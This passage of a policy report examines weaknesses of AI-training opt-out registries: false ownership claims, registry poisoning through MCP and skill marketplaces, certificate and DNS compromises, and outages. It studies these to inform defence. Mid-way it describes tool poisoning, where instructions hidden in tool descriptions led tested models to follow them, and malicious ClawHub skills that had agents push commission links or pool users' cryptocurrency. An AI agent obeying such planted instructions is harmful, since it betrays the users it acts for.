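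MediaMuv used Content ID through an established intermediary that had direct access, and misled both that company and YouTube. The scheme ran from 2017 until at least April 2021, according to TorrentFreak's *U.S. Indicts Two Men for Running a $20 Million YouTube Content ID* (2021). The EU's proposed opt-out registry would also take registrations through intermediaries, so its central operator could receive false claims from organizations it has good reason to trust.

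The fraud probably lasted so long because it took little from most of its victims, an average of about $470 per title over roughly four years. The men also mostly chose Spanish-language music whose owners were not yet collecting anything on YouTube, so those owners had no payments from the site that they would notice losing.

A federal court sentenced Teran to 70 months in prison and Batista Fernandez to 46. About 800 artists came forward, and the court ordered the men to pay them $3,365,352.85, according to TorrentFreak's *YouTube Copyright ID Scammers Must Pay Artists $3.3m Restitution*. That is about 14% of what the men took. They also had to forfeit bank accounts, houses and cars. The prosecution worked only because the sums were large enough to interest tax investigators and the men were within a US court's jurisdiction.

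### Does a verified signer make a declaration reliable?

Some registries address false claims by verifying who signs them. This assumes that the registry has correctly identified the signer, that the signer knows who owns the work and has reason to tell the truth, and that somebody will notice a false declaration and hold the signer responsible.

The premise about identity is sound if the registry uses strong credentials, as CommonsDB does. Anyone can check its suppliers' credentials without contacting the suppliers.

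It is less certain whether the signer knows the facts. Keller and colleagues note that CommonsDB's first two suppliers decide on a work's status in different ways, and they expect the two methods to differ in accuracy. Wikimedia Commons relies on its volunteers' judgement. Europeana gathers collections from museums and archives and trusts those institutions, so the organization that signs may not be the one that examined the work.

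A supplier can explain why it considers a work to be in the public domain, for instance because the author died long ago. That would help a reader judge the declaration, but the field is optional, and Europeana generally does not record such reasons. When a supplier does give a reason, CommonsDB keeps it in the full record but leaves it out of the thin public registry that machines query, so a training pipeline that reads only the registry does not receive it.

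Some signers have more reason than others to make false declarations. A national museum gains nothing by declaring a living photographer's work free to use. MediaMuv, however, could have obtained a genuine certificate in its own name and used it to put valid signatures on all 50,000 false claims.

Verified identity makes a dishonest signer easier to find and punish, which deters people who have assets or a reputation to lose. But somebody has to discover the lie first, and a signature does not help with that. The MediaMuv fraud lasted about four years, even though the company used its own name.

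A verified signature is good evidence of who is responsible for a declaration. It supports the declaration's truth only when there are separate reasons to believe the signer is careful and honest, as there are for the museums that supply CommonsDB.

### Who settles a conflict

When two declarations about the same file disagree, at least one may be false. Keller and colleagues distinguish real conflicts from apparent ones. If Brandt declares that Varga's picture is in the public domain and Varga declares that it is in copyright, one of them is wrong. But both statements can be true when a museum offers the same image under two open licences. Software can detect that two records differ, but somebody who understands copyright has to work out whether the conflict is real.

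CommonsDB leaves resolving conflicting declarations to its suppliers, an arrangement that McCarthy and Keller call "delegated conflict resolution". This keeps the decision with people who know the works, preserves a clear record of who declared what, and avoids the expense of a tribunal. It is probably the best choice for a small group of museums and archives.

If Brandt made an honest mistake about the print, a message might be enough. If he is lying, he will maintain his claim, and nobody in the system has the job of overruling him. Keller and colleagues think CommonsDB's operators could become liable if somebody told them about a false record and they refused to correct it. That gives the operators a legal reason to respond to complaints, but not to look for errors themselves.

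Other registries put pressure on claimants to settle their disputes. According to IDA, a database that collecting societies use for films and television programmes, nobody can distribute royalties for a work while the claims to it conflict, so neither side is paid until they agree. An opt-out registry has no royalties to withhold, and even with IDA, a false claimant with nothing to lose can hold up the real owner's income.

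The domain name system provides an example of central arbitration. Under a policy that applies to .com and many other endings, a trademark owner can file a complaint against the holder of a domain name. The owner must show that the domain name is confusingly similar to its mark, that the holder has no legitimate interest in it, and that the holder registered and used it in bad faith. A panel of one or three experts reads the written arguments and can order a transfer. The World Intellectual Property Organization, which handles many of these disputes, charges $1,500 for a case with one panelist and up to five domain names, and the complainant usually pays the fee.

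False claimants use this process too. Panels can find that a complainant engaged in reverse domain name hijacking, which means using the policy in bad faith to try to take a name from its rightful holder. In January 2001, a panel made this finding against the German broadcaster Deutsche Welle, which had tried to obtain dw.com from DiamondWare, an American software company. In 2013, another panel made the same finding against the American politician Ron Paul, who had filed a complaint over ronpaul.org after its holder offered to give it to him for free.

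Nobody doubted the identity of either complainant. Both also had a real connection to the disputed name, which is common because false claimants of this kind exaggerate a right more often than they invent one. The panels decided correctly because the holders defended themselves, but a finding of reverse hijacking carries no fine, and holders normally still pay for their own lawyers.

Copyright disputes would be harder to arbitrate than domain name disputes. A domain name has one registered holder and a dated history, whereas a panel on Varga's picture might need her original files, Brandt's sales contract and the law of two countries. Arbitration would also cost $150 million if 1% of 10 million declarations conflicted and each case cost $1,500. A registry open to the public would still need somebody with authority to decide cases in which neither side gives way, or its answers would favour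 the more stubborn claimant.

### Screening ten million declarations

A registry could instead use software to flag declarations that look false before anybody complains. But most declarations will be true, so even a good screen will raise many false alarms.

Suppose, using invented rates, that a registry holds 10 million ownership declarations, of which 0.5% are false, and that a screen flags 90% of the false ones and 2% of the true ones. The screen catches 45,000 of the 50,000 false declarations and misses 5,000. It also flags 199,000 of the 9,950,000 true ones. The registry's staff therefore have 244,000 flags to review, and only about 18% of them are right.

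In general, if *p* is the share of declarations that are false, *s* the share of false ones that the screen catches and *f* the share of true ones that it wrongly flags, then the share of flags that are right is:

*ps* / [*ps* + (1 − *p*)*f*]

The result depends heavily on how common false declarations are. Only *p* changes between the rows of the table. The last row uses a rate close to the share of requests submitted through YouTube's public form that YouTube finds abusive.

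| False declarations | Flags | Share of flags that are right | False declarations missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05% | 204,400 | 2% | 500 |
| 0.5% | 244,000 | 18% | 5,000 |
| 6% | 728,000 | 74% | 60,000 |

At 0.5%, a registry that automatically suspended every flagged record would suspend the records of more than four honest owners for each false claim it stopped. If staff reviewed the flags instead and spent ten minutes on each, they would need about 40,700 hours, or a year's work for 23 people. Ten minutes is optimistic, because ownership may depend on private contracts.

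Reviewing claimants rather than individual works would help a great deal. MediaMuv alone claimed more than 50,000 titles, as many as all the false declarations in the example. If all of a claimant's declarations are false, a reviewer needs to investigate only one. If one in ten is false, a random sample of 30 has about a 96% chance of including at least one false declaration. This would not catch 50,000 people who each made a single false claim, but each person would profit less from that kind of fraud.

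For each work in the sample, the reviewer needs evidence of ownership from someone other than the claimant, such as a reply from the artist. MediaMuv's forged documents would have deceived a reviewer who only asked the company for its paperwork.

### False refusals and false licences

The effect of a false declaration depends on whether the claimant refuses or permits AI training. If Brandt falsely claims Varga's picture and refuses training on it, and she wanted to refuse anyway, nothing changes for now. If he falsely claims 100,000 public domain photographs and refuses training on them, developers lose the use of them, and probably nobody will complain, because no individual owner has lost anything. Once somebody corrects the records, though, developers can use the photographs to train their next model.

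A false licence is harder to repair. If Brandt sells a developer permission to train on Varga's picture, a court can later make him hand over the money, as one did with part of MediaMuv's, but the picture is hard to remove from the finished model. The developer could train a new model without it, though it is unlikely to do so for one photograph.

Brandt could also combine the two frauds by registering a refusal for pictures he does not own and then offering to lift it for a fee. Developers would have reason to pay, because the registry would list him as the owner and a genuine refusal would have legal force. The false refusal would then cause economic harm, even though it is the kind of error that is easier to reverse.

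A registry has good reason to demand stronger proof from someone who permits training than from someone who refuses it, because a false licence does more lasting damage than a false refusal. The Hamburg court's remarks are consistent with this rule, since they allow more people to refuse than to permit. The rule is weak against bulk refusals, because it makes sense to accept less proof from a photographer with 300 pictures but not from a stranger who claims a million.

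The danger to AI opt-out registries is so far inferred from these older systems. Bitkom warned that anyone could register other people's content in Spawning's registry but named no instance of it, and Keller and colleagues treat misrepresentation by a CommonsDB supplier as a theoretical risk. The lack of reported cases is weak evidence that such abuse has not happened, because a registry that does not check ownership cannot count its false claims. False claimants have also had little to gain, since an entry in an opt-out registry earns nothing until developers consult it and pay for permission. By contrast, Content ID had paid rightsholders more than $12 billion by the end of 2024, which made false claims to songs worth the risk.

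## Registry poisoning

MediaMuv had to convince YouTube that it owned particular songs. Registry poisoning, which corrupts a registry's records or takes over what they point to, often needs no such claim. There are four main ways to do it:

- Somebody submits many bad entries, and the registry accepts them.
- Somebody other than the claimant alters a good record.
- The record stays the same, but the account or address it points to changes hands.
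- Somebody breaks into the operator's own systems and writes whatever records they like.

Each kind of poisoning needs a different repair. An operator can delete bad entries and restore an altered record from a backup. A backup doesn't help when an address listed in a record now belongs to someone else, because the record itself never changed. After a break-in, the operator may not be able to trust its own logs.

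### Poisoned training data and hidden instructions

People who work on AI security also use "poisoning" for two other attacks. In training data poisoning, an attacker plants examples in the material a model learns from, and the effect stays in the model after training. A poisoned registry record changes the answer a relying party receives, so once the operator corrects the record, the next lookup returns the right answer. The correction may still come too late for Ines Varga if a developer has already trained on her picture.

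Tool poisoning means hiding instructions in a tool's description, which can mislead a model even if the registry has correctly verified the publisher. Li and Gao (2025), in *A First Look at the Security Issues in the Model Context Protocol*, treat this as a second stage of attack, after a malicious tool has got through the registry. They tested it in mid-2025 with three language models in four applications. In most combinations, the models usually followed the planted instructions, though GPT-4o was the most resistant. Those models are now old, and five runs per combination are enough to show that an attack is possible but too few to estimate how often it would work. In real listings, they found only 18 servers with suspicious descriptions, and most of those were demonstrations of the problem.

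The two attacks combine easily, since a person who takes over a tool's record or its code can usually rewrite its description too.

### Where 67,057 records lead

Li and Gao collected 67,057 MCP servers from six registries in June and July 2025, before the official MCP registry opened. Four of the six (mcp.so, MCP Market, MCP Store and Pulse MCP) are directories. They list a name, a description and a link to the program, which is hosted on another site (GitHub in 99% of cases). The other two, Smithery and the package store npm, host files themselves.

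The directories listed 52,539 servers, and 1,379 of their links were dead. The share of dead links ranged from 0.14% at Pulse MCP to 6.75% at mcp.so. For 212 of the dead links, the GitHub account no longer existed and its name was available. Anyone who registered that name could have put a different program at the address the directory still listed.

Some working links were also at risk. When a developer renames a GitHub account, GitHub forwards visitors from the old address, but only until somebody else claims the old name and recreates the project. Li and Gao found 304 renamed accounts open to this takeover. In 139 cases, the developer had resubmitted the server under the new name, so users could see both entries and choose the outdated one.

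Li and Gao found 408 groups of packages on npm whose names differed only in additions such as "mcp" or "server". In 80.6% of the groups, the packages had different maintainers. Much of this similarity is probably innocent, because two developers who connect a model to the same service will both want to use that service's name.

These figures measure exposure, not attacks. Li and Gao submitted nothing to a public registry and report no case of these accounts being taken over. The account figures may also be too high. Li and Gao checked whether an account's name was free, but GitHub retires the names of sufficiently popular projects, so a stranger could not have recreated all of them.

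In *Context Matters*, Holzbauer, Schmidt and colleagues (2026) used a stricter test to study skills, which are packages of written instructions, sometimes with scripts, that teach an agent to do a task. For projects with at least five stars (GitHub's version of a bookmark), they checked whether GitHub would let a new owner recreate the project. Seven were vulnerable, and 121 skills on the marketplaces Skills.sh and SkillsDirectory depended on them. On Skills.sh, the median vulnerable skill had 25 downloads and the most popular had 2,032. An attacker would gain little from most of these skills, but a marketplace has no good reason to leave the most popular one exposed.

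The repairs so far are incomplete. Holzbauer and colleagues kept control of the vulnerable account names they had registered, notified the marketplaces, and advised them to distribute skills directly instead of linking to GitHub. Li and Gao report no fix for the accounts they found.

The researchers had more success when they reported exposed GitHub access keys. Nine listings on mcp.so displayed their owners' keys, five of which still worked, and anyone who copied a working key could have altered the owner's program. The site never replied to the report, but when the researchers checked again, only one expired key was left.

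A directory could fix much of this with little effort. GitHub holds a deleted account's name for 90 days, so a directory that checked its links every month would find the dead ones before a stranger could claim the account names. It could also update an old address as soon as GitHub started redirecting it.

Opt-out registries that use content fingerprints are less exposed, because a fingerprint comes from the picture itself and cannot change hands. However, someone else can still gain control of the claimant's account. If Varga proved her identity through her web domain and later let it expire, the domain's next owner might pass the same control check and change her refusals.

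### Hundreds of malicious skills on ClawHub

The clearest case of mass submission involves ClawHub, the public skill registry for OpenClaw, an open-source agent that became very popular in early 2026. According to *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (2026), publishers needed only an instruction file and an account more than a week old to publish a skill.

The first malicious skills in this wave appeared on 27 January, and a much larger batch followed between 31 January and 2 February, according to OpenSourceMalware's *Malicious ClawHub Skills Target OpenClaw Users* (2026). They posed as useful tools, such as cryptocurrency trackers and video summarisers, and led users to install programs that steal passwords, access keys and cryptocurrency. The security company Koi (2026) checked all 2,857 skills then on ClawHub and judged 341 malicious, 335 of them apparently from a single campaign.

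Other investigators got very different totals. The table includes a count by the Chinese security company Antiy, cited in *Towards Secure Agent Skills*, and one from the security company Snyk's 2026 report, *Exploring the Emerging Threats of the Agent Skill Ecosystem*.

| Who counted | Malicious skills | What the count covers |
|---|---|---|
| Koi, first audit | 341 | All 2,857 skills |
| OpenSourceMalware | 386 | Seven accounts |
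| Antiy, by 5 February | At least 1,184 | Twelve accounts |
| Koi, by 16 February | 824 | More than 10,700 skills |
| Snyk | 76 | Only skills that its staff confirmed by hand |

These counts are not directly comparable. Snyk did not have time to review everything its scanner flagged, and it counted each republished copy separately. OpenSourceMalware's text gives 386 as the size of the second batch, but its table reaches 386 only by including the first. Antiy's figure is higher than the one Koi published eleven days later. The safest conclusion is that there were several hundred malicious skills, including many near-copies. By Koi's figures, they made up about 12% of the registry at first and less than 8% two weeks later, because honest publishers were adding skills faster than malicious ones were.

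Very few accounts were responsible for the campaign. OpenSourceMalware attributed 354 of the 386 skills it identified to one user, and VirusTotal (2026), a service that scans files for malware, had analysed 314 skills from the same user, with the number still growing. This user published 28 versions of one fake updating tool. A daily limit on the number of skills a new account could publish would have slowed the campaign considerably, although the attackers could have opened more accounts.

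The number of people the attack harmed is much less clear. OpenSourceMalware counted almost 7,000 downloads for the main account, but a download does not necessarily mean an infection, and *Towards Secure Agent Skills* reports that the attackers inflated download counts to make their skills look popular. None of the investigators gives a number of victims or an amount stolen.

The earliest skills had been listed for about five days when Koi published its findings on 1 February. Koi gave ClawHub a full list for removal. OpenSourceMalware said it had contacted the administrators and OpenClaw's creator, Peter Steinberger, several times before getting a reply. ClawHub deleted the main account, but most of the skills were still in the project's public copy on GitHub when OpenSourceMalware last updated its post on 3 February.

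### What scanning changed

A few days later, OpenClaw announced that VirusTotal would scan every skill on ClawHub. The registry would automatically approve skills rated benign, put warnings on those rated suspicious, and block downloads of those rated malicious. It would also rescan active skills daily. OpenClaw said this was "not a silver bullet", because a harmful instruction in ordinary language does not look like a virus.

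Attackers adapted within days. OpenSourceMalware's *Malicious ClawHub Skills Use External Websites to Hide in Plain Sight* describes 40 skills from two accounts that kept the harmful program on an outside website, so the scanner found nothing harmful in the skills. The site's hosting company had taken it down by 9 February, which stopped all 40 skills from delivering the program.

Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, found five more malicious skills that ClawHub had not blocked between February and May. One was still available in mid-May, although another security company had exposed it in March. ClawHub deleted all five and banned the accounts after Unit 42 reported them. Palo Alto Networks sells protection against such skills, and five is a small number in a registry of tens of thousands. But the two-month delay in removing a skill that had already been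 exposed is a bad sign.

The best evidence on the scanners comes from *After the Party* (Xiong and Zhang, 2026). By June, ClawHub listed 65,175 skills and displayed results from three scanners. The scanners disagreed about 23,702 of the 61,990 skills that all three had assessed. Two reviewers then judged 180 skills without seeing the scanners' results. With the results weighted to represent the 276 skills that Xiong and Zhang sampled from, the best scanner caught 61% of the skills that the reviewers thought needed human attention, and the worst caught 22%. The reviewers also had concerns about 24% of the skills that no scanner had flagged.

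The reviewers flagged any definite concern about matters such as privacy or money, so these rates do not mean that a quarter of ClawHub's apparently clean skills are malware. The 276 skills were also unusual because they had to match copies archived in March exactly, and most of ClawHub's skills had been added or changed since then.

Holzbauer and colleagues found the opposite problem, that scanners raise far too many alarms. In 2,887 cases where scanners had flagged a skill, they compared the skill with the software project around it, and only 15 still looked suspicious. A skill that runs commands on a server may look dangerous alone but make sense inside a server-management project. This result may not apply to ClawHub, whose skills the researchers left out because they have no surrounding project. A careful attacker could also build a respectable-looking project around a harmful skill.

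Both findings can be true, since a scanner can flag thousands of harmless skills and still miss harmful ones. If ClawHub blocked every skill that at least one scanner flagged, it would remove 24,148 of the 61,990 skills (39%), but blocking only those labelled malicious would remove very few. Among the skills listed in June, the language-model scanner had labelled 22,862 suspicious and one malicious, and VirusTotal had labelled 4,643 suspicious and 210 malicious.

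### Good records that somebody else changed

An attacker who can change a trusted record does not need to persuade users to trust a new one. On 27 August 2013, the Syrian Electronic Army, a hacker group that supported Syria's government, changed the record that directs visitors to nytimes.com. The group did this without breaking into the newspaper's own systems, by using the login of a reseller that worked with the newspaper's registrar, Melbourne IT. Many readers could not reach the site for hours, and for some the problem lasted into the next day because internet providers temporarily store copies of domain records. Melbourne IT restored the record and changed the reseller's password. It said that domain names on the same account with an additional lock were not affected.

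The New York Times noticed the attack on it at once because its website disappeared, but the attackers in a campaign known as Sea Turtle were much quieter. In April 2019, Cisco's security researchers reported that the campaign had compromised at least 40 organizations in 13 countries, mostly in the Middle East and North Africa, over about two years. The main targets included foreign ministries, intelligence agencies and energy companies. The attackers altered domain records, sometimes for only minutes, so that people logging in to their organization's systems gave their passwords to the attackers instead.

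Sea Turtle also compromised organizations that manage domain names, including the one that runs Greece's .gr domain. It disclosed the break-in on 19 April 2019, but Cisco found that the attackers still had access five days later. In January, after a wave of similar attacks, the US government had ordered its civilian agencies to check their domain records within ten business days, change the passwords for the accounts controlling them, and add a second login step.

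A brief change to a permission registry might go unnoticed. If somebody switched a picture agency's records to "allowed" for an hour and then switched them back, a developer that queried the registry during that hour would get a false permission for every picture. By the time the agency next looked, its records would be correct again. For the agency to find out, the registry would need to keep a history of changes and alert the agency to each one.

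Attackers have already altered good records in a registry that AI coding tools use. Open VSX distributes extensions for code editors, including the AI editors Cursor and Windsurf. In October 2025, malware called GlassWorm spread through the registry inside extensions that developers already used. The Eclipse Foundation, which runs Open VSX, said some developers had accidentally exposed their publishing keys and nobody had broken into the registry. It removed the malicious extensions, cancelled the exposed keys and said new keys would expire sooner. It also said an early figure of 35,800 downloads overstated the number of people affected because bots had inflated it.

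In all three cases the registry's software worked as designed, accepting changes from anyone with the right login or key. Stricter checks when the owner first registered would not have helped.

### DigiNotar

DigiNotar was a Dutch certificate authority for ordinary websites and the government's online services. In 2011, an intruder broke into its systems and issued false certificates, which browsers accepted because they carried DigiNotar's genuine signature. Fox-IT, the security company that investigated, identified 531 of them, for names that included Google, Skype and the CIA.

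The dates show how long DigiNotar kept the problem to itself:

| Date in 2011 | Event |
|---|---|
| 17 June | The intruder controls some of DigiNotar's web servers |
| 10 July | The intruder issues the first false certificate, for Google |
| 19 July | DigiNotar discovers false certificates and starts revoking them, but tells neither the public nor browser makers |
| 4 August | Heavy use of the false Google certificate begins |
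| 28 August | A Gmail user in Iran reports a browser warning |
| 29 August | DigiNotar revokes the Google certificate |
| 30 August | DigiNotar's owner, VASCO, discloses the break-in |

DigiNotar had missed the Google certificate when it revoked the others in July. Anyone who held the certificate and could redirect a person's internet traffic could pose as Google and read their email. Browsers may check with the issuing authority whether a certificate is still valid, and Fox-IT used DigiNotar's logs of these checks to count about 300,000 internet addresses that had encountered the false certificate, nearly all in Iran. The number of people affected may differ from the number of addresses, and the logs do not show whose messages the attackers actually read. But the pattern strongly suggests that someone was spying on Iranians on a large scale.

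The Gmail user saw a warning because Google had built into Chrome a short list of the authorities allowed to issue certificates for Google's sites, and DigiNotar was not on it. Most websites had no such protection, so a false certificate for a smaller company might have gone unnoticed for much longer.

DigiNotar could not repair its records by deleting the false ones. The intruder had tampered with its logs, and Fox-IT found traces of certificates that nobody could match to a known website. DigiNotar's checking service had returned "good" for any certificate not on its list of revoked certificates, including false ones the company did not know about. From 1 September, the service returned "good" only for certificates that DigiNotar knew it had issued properly.

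Google, Mozilla and Microsoft could not wait for a complete list of the fraudulent certificates, so they stopped trusting all DigiNotar certificates within about a week of the disclosure. They first made exceptions for the Dutch government's certificates, but on 3 September the government itself stopped trusting DigiNotar and took over running the company. Microsoft delayed its update in the Netherlands at the government's request, so that public services had time to replace their certificates. DigiNotar went bankrupt on 20 September.

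Fox-IT found basic failings, including outdated software on the public web servers and a single weak password that gave access to every certificate-issuing server. These made the break-in easier, but DigiNotar gave the attackers another six weeks by staying silent. If it had warned Google and the browser makers on 19 July, they could have blocked its certificates before the attackers began using them heavily in August.

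### A flaw at Smithery

Smithery, one of the six registries that Li and Gao studied, runs many of its listed MCP servers on its own infrastructure. In June 2025, the security company GitGuardian found a flaw that let it obtain a key controlling more than 3,000 of them. An attacker with the key could have changed what those servers did and collected the passwords and access keys that users sent through them. Smithery fixed the flaw within days of GitGuardian's report, and GitGuardian found no sign that anyone else had used it.

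The Smithery case points to a risk in Holzbauer and colleagues' advice that marketplaces should distribute skills themselves. Doing so largely removes the danger of a stranger taking over an abandoned GitHub account, but it also means that one break-in at the marketplace can affect every tool it distributes. Storing copies of files is less risky than running the tools, because a marketplace that only stores files does not handle its users' passwords for other services.

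### Do agents make the harm larger?

Poisoning will probably do more damage when agents use a registry, mainly because agents can choose tools without asking anyone, they often run the newest version automatically, and many of the catalogues they use are copies of one another.

The evidence on whether automatic tool choice adds to the danger is mixed. In the first ClawHub campaign, the attackers mostly relied on persuading people to install an extra program, as criminals have done for decades. Li and Gao's experiments suggest that software between the model and the tool can add to the danger. When two tools had the same name, Cursor ran whichever came first in its list, even if the model had chosen the other. Cursor classified this as a functional issue. However, all four applications they tested asked the user to approve each use of a tool unless the user had turned approval off. The risk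 therefore depends heavily on that setting, and people who want an agent to work unattended have a strong reason to turn approval off.

Two of the skills that Unit 42 found are better evidence of a new kind of attack, because the agent did the harm in the course of its normal work and no one had to be persuaded to install a suspicious program. One was presented as a financial adviser and instructed the agent to recommend products through links that earned its publisher a commission. The other got agents to pool cryptocurrency in its operator's wallet, as part of a scheme to profit from a new token. Unit 42 doesn't say how many people lost money.

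Automatic updates make a poisoned record spread faster. Li and Gao point out that a common way of starting an MCP server downloads the newest version every time, so a user who carefully checked a tool in March may be running different code in April. Automatic updates also helped GlassWorm spread, since code editors usually update their extensions without asking. But updates deliver repairs just as quickly, and a user who never updates keeps every flaw the tool had when they installed it. Updates do the most damage when an attacker controls the publisher's account and can release the next version. The publisher of the financial adviser skill could change the agent's advice without updating the copy on ClawHub, because the skill fetched its list of about 60 products from the publisher's website each time it ran.

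The evidence is strongest for copied catalogues. OpenSourceMalware found that skills OpenClaw had deleted from ClawHub remained in the project's public GitHub copy, which many people were copying for their own use. OpenSourceMalware raised this with OpenClaw several times. According to Xiong and Zhang, the GitHub copy was no longer accessible by June. Closing it did not remove the copies people had already made. Holzbauer and colleagues also downloaded skills from three marketplaces and GitHub, and found that about a fifth were duplicates of skills they had already found in another of these sources.

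An opt-out registry that lets developers keep local copies, as CommonsDB does, would have the same weakness. Suppose an attacker changed Varga's record to "allowed" and the operator corrected it the next day. A developer that copied the registry in between would keep the false permission until it refreshed its copy, and might train on her picture months after the correction.

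## Single points of failure

A permission registry can let down everyone who relies on it even if nobody attacks it. The phrase "single point of failure" covers three situations:

- Nobody can reach the registry, so relying parties have to act without an answer.
- The registry is running but sends everyone the same wrong data.
- The registry has proved unreliable, but too many people depend on it to stop using it.

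Backup servers protect a registry against outages, but they distribute an incorrect record as efficiently as the main server does. A registry that never goes down may also be the hardest to remove, because nobody has had a reason to prepare an alternative.

### Browsers that carried on without an answer

Browser makers had to choose between failing open and failing closed when they built online certificate checks. A certificate authority sometimes has to revoke a certificate early, for example because a thief has stolen the website's key. A browser could find out through the Online Certificate Status Protocol (OCSP):

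1. The browser receives the website's certificate, which contains the address of the authority's checking service.
2. The browser sends the service a query about that certificate.
3. The service returns a signed answer, such as "good" or "revoked".
4. The browser loads the page or shows a warning.

If no answer came, browsers generally loaded the page anyway, with good reason. If they had blocked the page instead, an outage at one authority could have cut off every website that used its certificates, and nearly all of those websites were harmless. Many hotel and airport networks also block traffic until a guest logs in, so a browser that required an answer might have been unable to load the login page.

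But failing open made the check nearly useless against someone with a stolen certificate. To misuse it, the thief usually has to intercept the visitor's connection, and anyone who can do that can also block the query. The browser then gets no answer and loads the thief's page. In *Let's Encrypt to End OCSP Support in 2025*, Helme recalls that he called revocation broken in 2017 and published a demonstration in 2020 that checking was pointless.

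Browsers could fail closed when a certificate carried a "Must-Staple" marker, which required the website to supply a signed revocation status with the certificate. The website fetched this status in advance, and it stayed valid for a while, so a short outage at the authority did no harm. Let's Encrypt, the free certificate authority, stopped issuing these certificates in 2025, according to *Support for OCSP Must-Staple Now Disabled*.

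Apple's experience shows that failing open also needs a time limit. Macs used OCSP to check software developers' certificates when people opened apps. On 12 November 2020, the day Apple released a new version of macOS, Apple's checking service became very slow, and apps on many Macs took a long time to open. Macs with no internet connection skipped the check and opened apps immediately, but connected Macs could still reach Apple's server, so they kept waiting for it to respond.

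Let's Encrypt shut down its OCSP service on 6 August 2025. *OCSP Service Has Reached End of Life* (Aas, 2025) gives privacy as the main reason. Each query showed Let's Encrypt which website someone at a given IP address was visiting, and a government could have compelled it to collect this information. The service was also expensive to run, handling about 340 billion requests a month at its peak. Let's Encrypt now publishes revocation information only as lists, which software can download without revealing anyone's browsing.

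Other organizations found the old service harder to give up. Google's certificate authority postponed shutting down its own version until 1 May 2026 because some users asked for more time, according to Google Trust Services' *October 2025* (2025).

### What is known about Spawning's downtime

Little public information exists about ordinary outages at Spawning, the company behind the Do Not Train Registry and ai.txt. Bitkom calls the registry a "systemic single point of failure" and mentions downtime at both services, but gives no dates, durations or number of failed lookups.

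There is better evidence that Spawning stopped maintaining them. Open Future's *Stakeholder's consultation and call for expression of interest* (2026), a response sent to the European Commission in January, reports that neither service appeared to be actively maintained and that Spawning's tools for them were no longer public. The datalicenses catalogue entry *Spawning Do Not Train Registry* describes the public site as under maintenance and the registry as apparently in transition.

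An abandoned registry may be worse for artists than an outage, because engineers usually work to end an outage, but an abandoned registry can stay offline while the artists who used it still believe they have refused to let AI systems train on their work.

What happens to their refusals depends partly on the developer's software. The code of datadiligence, Spawning's program for querying the registry, handles problems in three ways:

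- If the registry does not respond, the program's standard mode retries up to five times and then raises an error. The developer has to decide what to do next.
- If the developer has not set an access key, the program prints a warning, skips the registry and returns every address as allowed.
- If the registry sends a normal reply without the expected list of results, the program returns no allowed addresses.

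The same program can therefore fail open or fail closed, depending on what went wrong. The missing key is the most dangerous case for artists, because a developer who overlooks one line of output could build a whole dataset without checking a single refusal. An error is more inconvenient but much harder to miss.

### A registry that works 99.9% of the time

Even a well-run registry will fail to answer some lookups. In a hypothetical example, a registry is available 99.9% of the time, which allows almost nine hours of downtime a year. Developers send it a billion lookups, spread evenly over the year, and owners have opted out one work in ten.

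An outage at a central permission registry could leave lookups for a million different works unanswered. If the owners of 100,000 of those works have refused permission, developers who treat no answer as permission (failing open) will use those works against their owners' wishes. Developers who treat no answer as refusal (failing closed) will skip the 900,000 works that they could have used.

Availability is lower if a lookup needs several services in a row, such as one that checks a claimant's credentials, one that matches fingerprints and one that returns the permission. If each is available 99.9% of the time and they fail independently, all three are available about 99.7% of the time (0.999³).

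| Services needed | Lookups without an answer | Refused works used if developers fail open | Permitted works skipped if developers fail closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 1 million | 100,000 | 900,000 |
| Three | About 3 million | About 300,000 | About 2.7 million |

In general, with *N* lookups, availability *a* and a share *q* of works opted out, failing open produces *N*(1 − *a*)*q* false permissions, and failing closed produces *N*(1 − *a*)(1 − *q*) false refusals. Failing closed does less harm if one false permission is more than (1 − *q*)/*q* times as bad as one false refusal. That ratio is nine in this example, and it would be 99 if owners had opted out one work in a hundred.

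For AI training, failing closed is probably right even at fairly high ratios, because a false permission is hard to undo and a pipeline can retry failed lookups later.

A registry's average uptime is a poor measure of risk when someone benefits from failed lookups. A developer whose pipeline fails open, treating a missing answer as permission, gains extra training material from every outage and so has little reason to retry. An attacker who wants an agent to run a forbidden tool could block the lookup when the agent makes it, and high uptime during the rest of the year would not prevent this.

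### Replacing outages with old answers

A developer can avoid most outages by keeping a local copy of the registry, but then it will miss any refusal that an owner has recorded since the last update. Suppose that 0.1% of the refusals in the example are less than a day old. If a developer refreshes its copy every *T* days, the copy is on average *T*/2 days old, and the developer uses the following number of refused works by mistake:

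| Refresh | Average age of the copy | Refused works used |
|---|---|---|
| Every hour | 30 minutes | About 2,000 |
| Every day | 12 hours | 50,000 |
| Every two days | 1 day | 100,000 |
| Every week | 3.5 days | 350,000 |

A copy of the registry refreshed every two days therefore does as much damage as querying the live registry and failing open when it is down. A copy refreshed weekly does more damage, even though it never appears to be down.

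It is much better to query the live registry and use the copy only when the registry doesn't respond. In the example, 100,000 of the million failed lookups are for refused works. A daily copy would contain all but about 50 of those refusals if the outage was short. If the registry disappeared for good, the copy would become increasingly out of date.

The lists of revoked certificates involve the same compromise. A browser with yesterday's list will accept a certificate that its issuer revoked this morning, but a thief can no longer defeat the check by blocking one query.

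### One bad file across Cloudflare's network

On 18 November 2025, visitors to many websites got error pages because Cloudflare had sent a faulty file to its whole network. Cloudflare estimates that about 20% of websites use its services (Krebs on Security, 2025).

The file was part of Cloudflare's bot management, which scores each request by how likely it is to come from a program. Website owners can use the scores to decide which visitors to block. Cloudflare (2025) explained the failure in detail the same day:

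1. At 11:05 UTC, engineers changed the permissions on a database, as part of work to make it more secure and reliable.
2. A program that collected the traits used for scoring now found many of them twice, because its query did not specify which part of the database to search.
3. The program wrote the duplicates into the file, which Cloudflare's systems sent to every machine on the network, as they did every few minutes.
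4. The file exceeded the software's limit of 200 traits, and the software failed.

Cloudflare says the file doubled in size, but the number of traits must have more than tripled to pass the limit, because the scoring normally used only about 60.

The result depended on which version of Cloudflare's proxy software handled a website's traffic. The newer version returned errors. The older version kept running but gave every request a bot score of zero, so websites that used the scores to block bots also blocked ordinary visitors. Websites on the older version that did not use the scores in their rules were unaffected.

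The zero scores are the more worrying failure for a permission registry. An error page shows that something has broken, and a relying party can have a rule for it. A score of zero looked like a normal answer, so no rule about failing open or closed would have applied. Similarly, if an opt-out registry mistakenly returned "allowed" for every work, a pipeline would keep running as usual.

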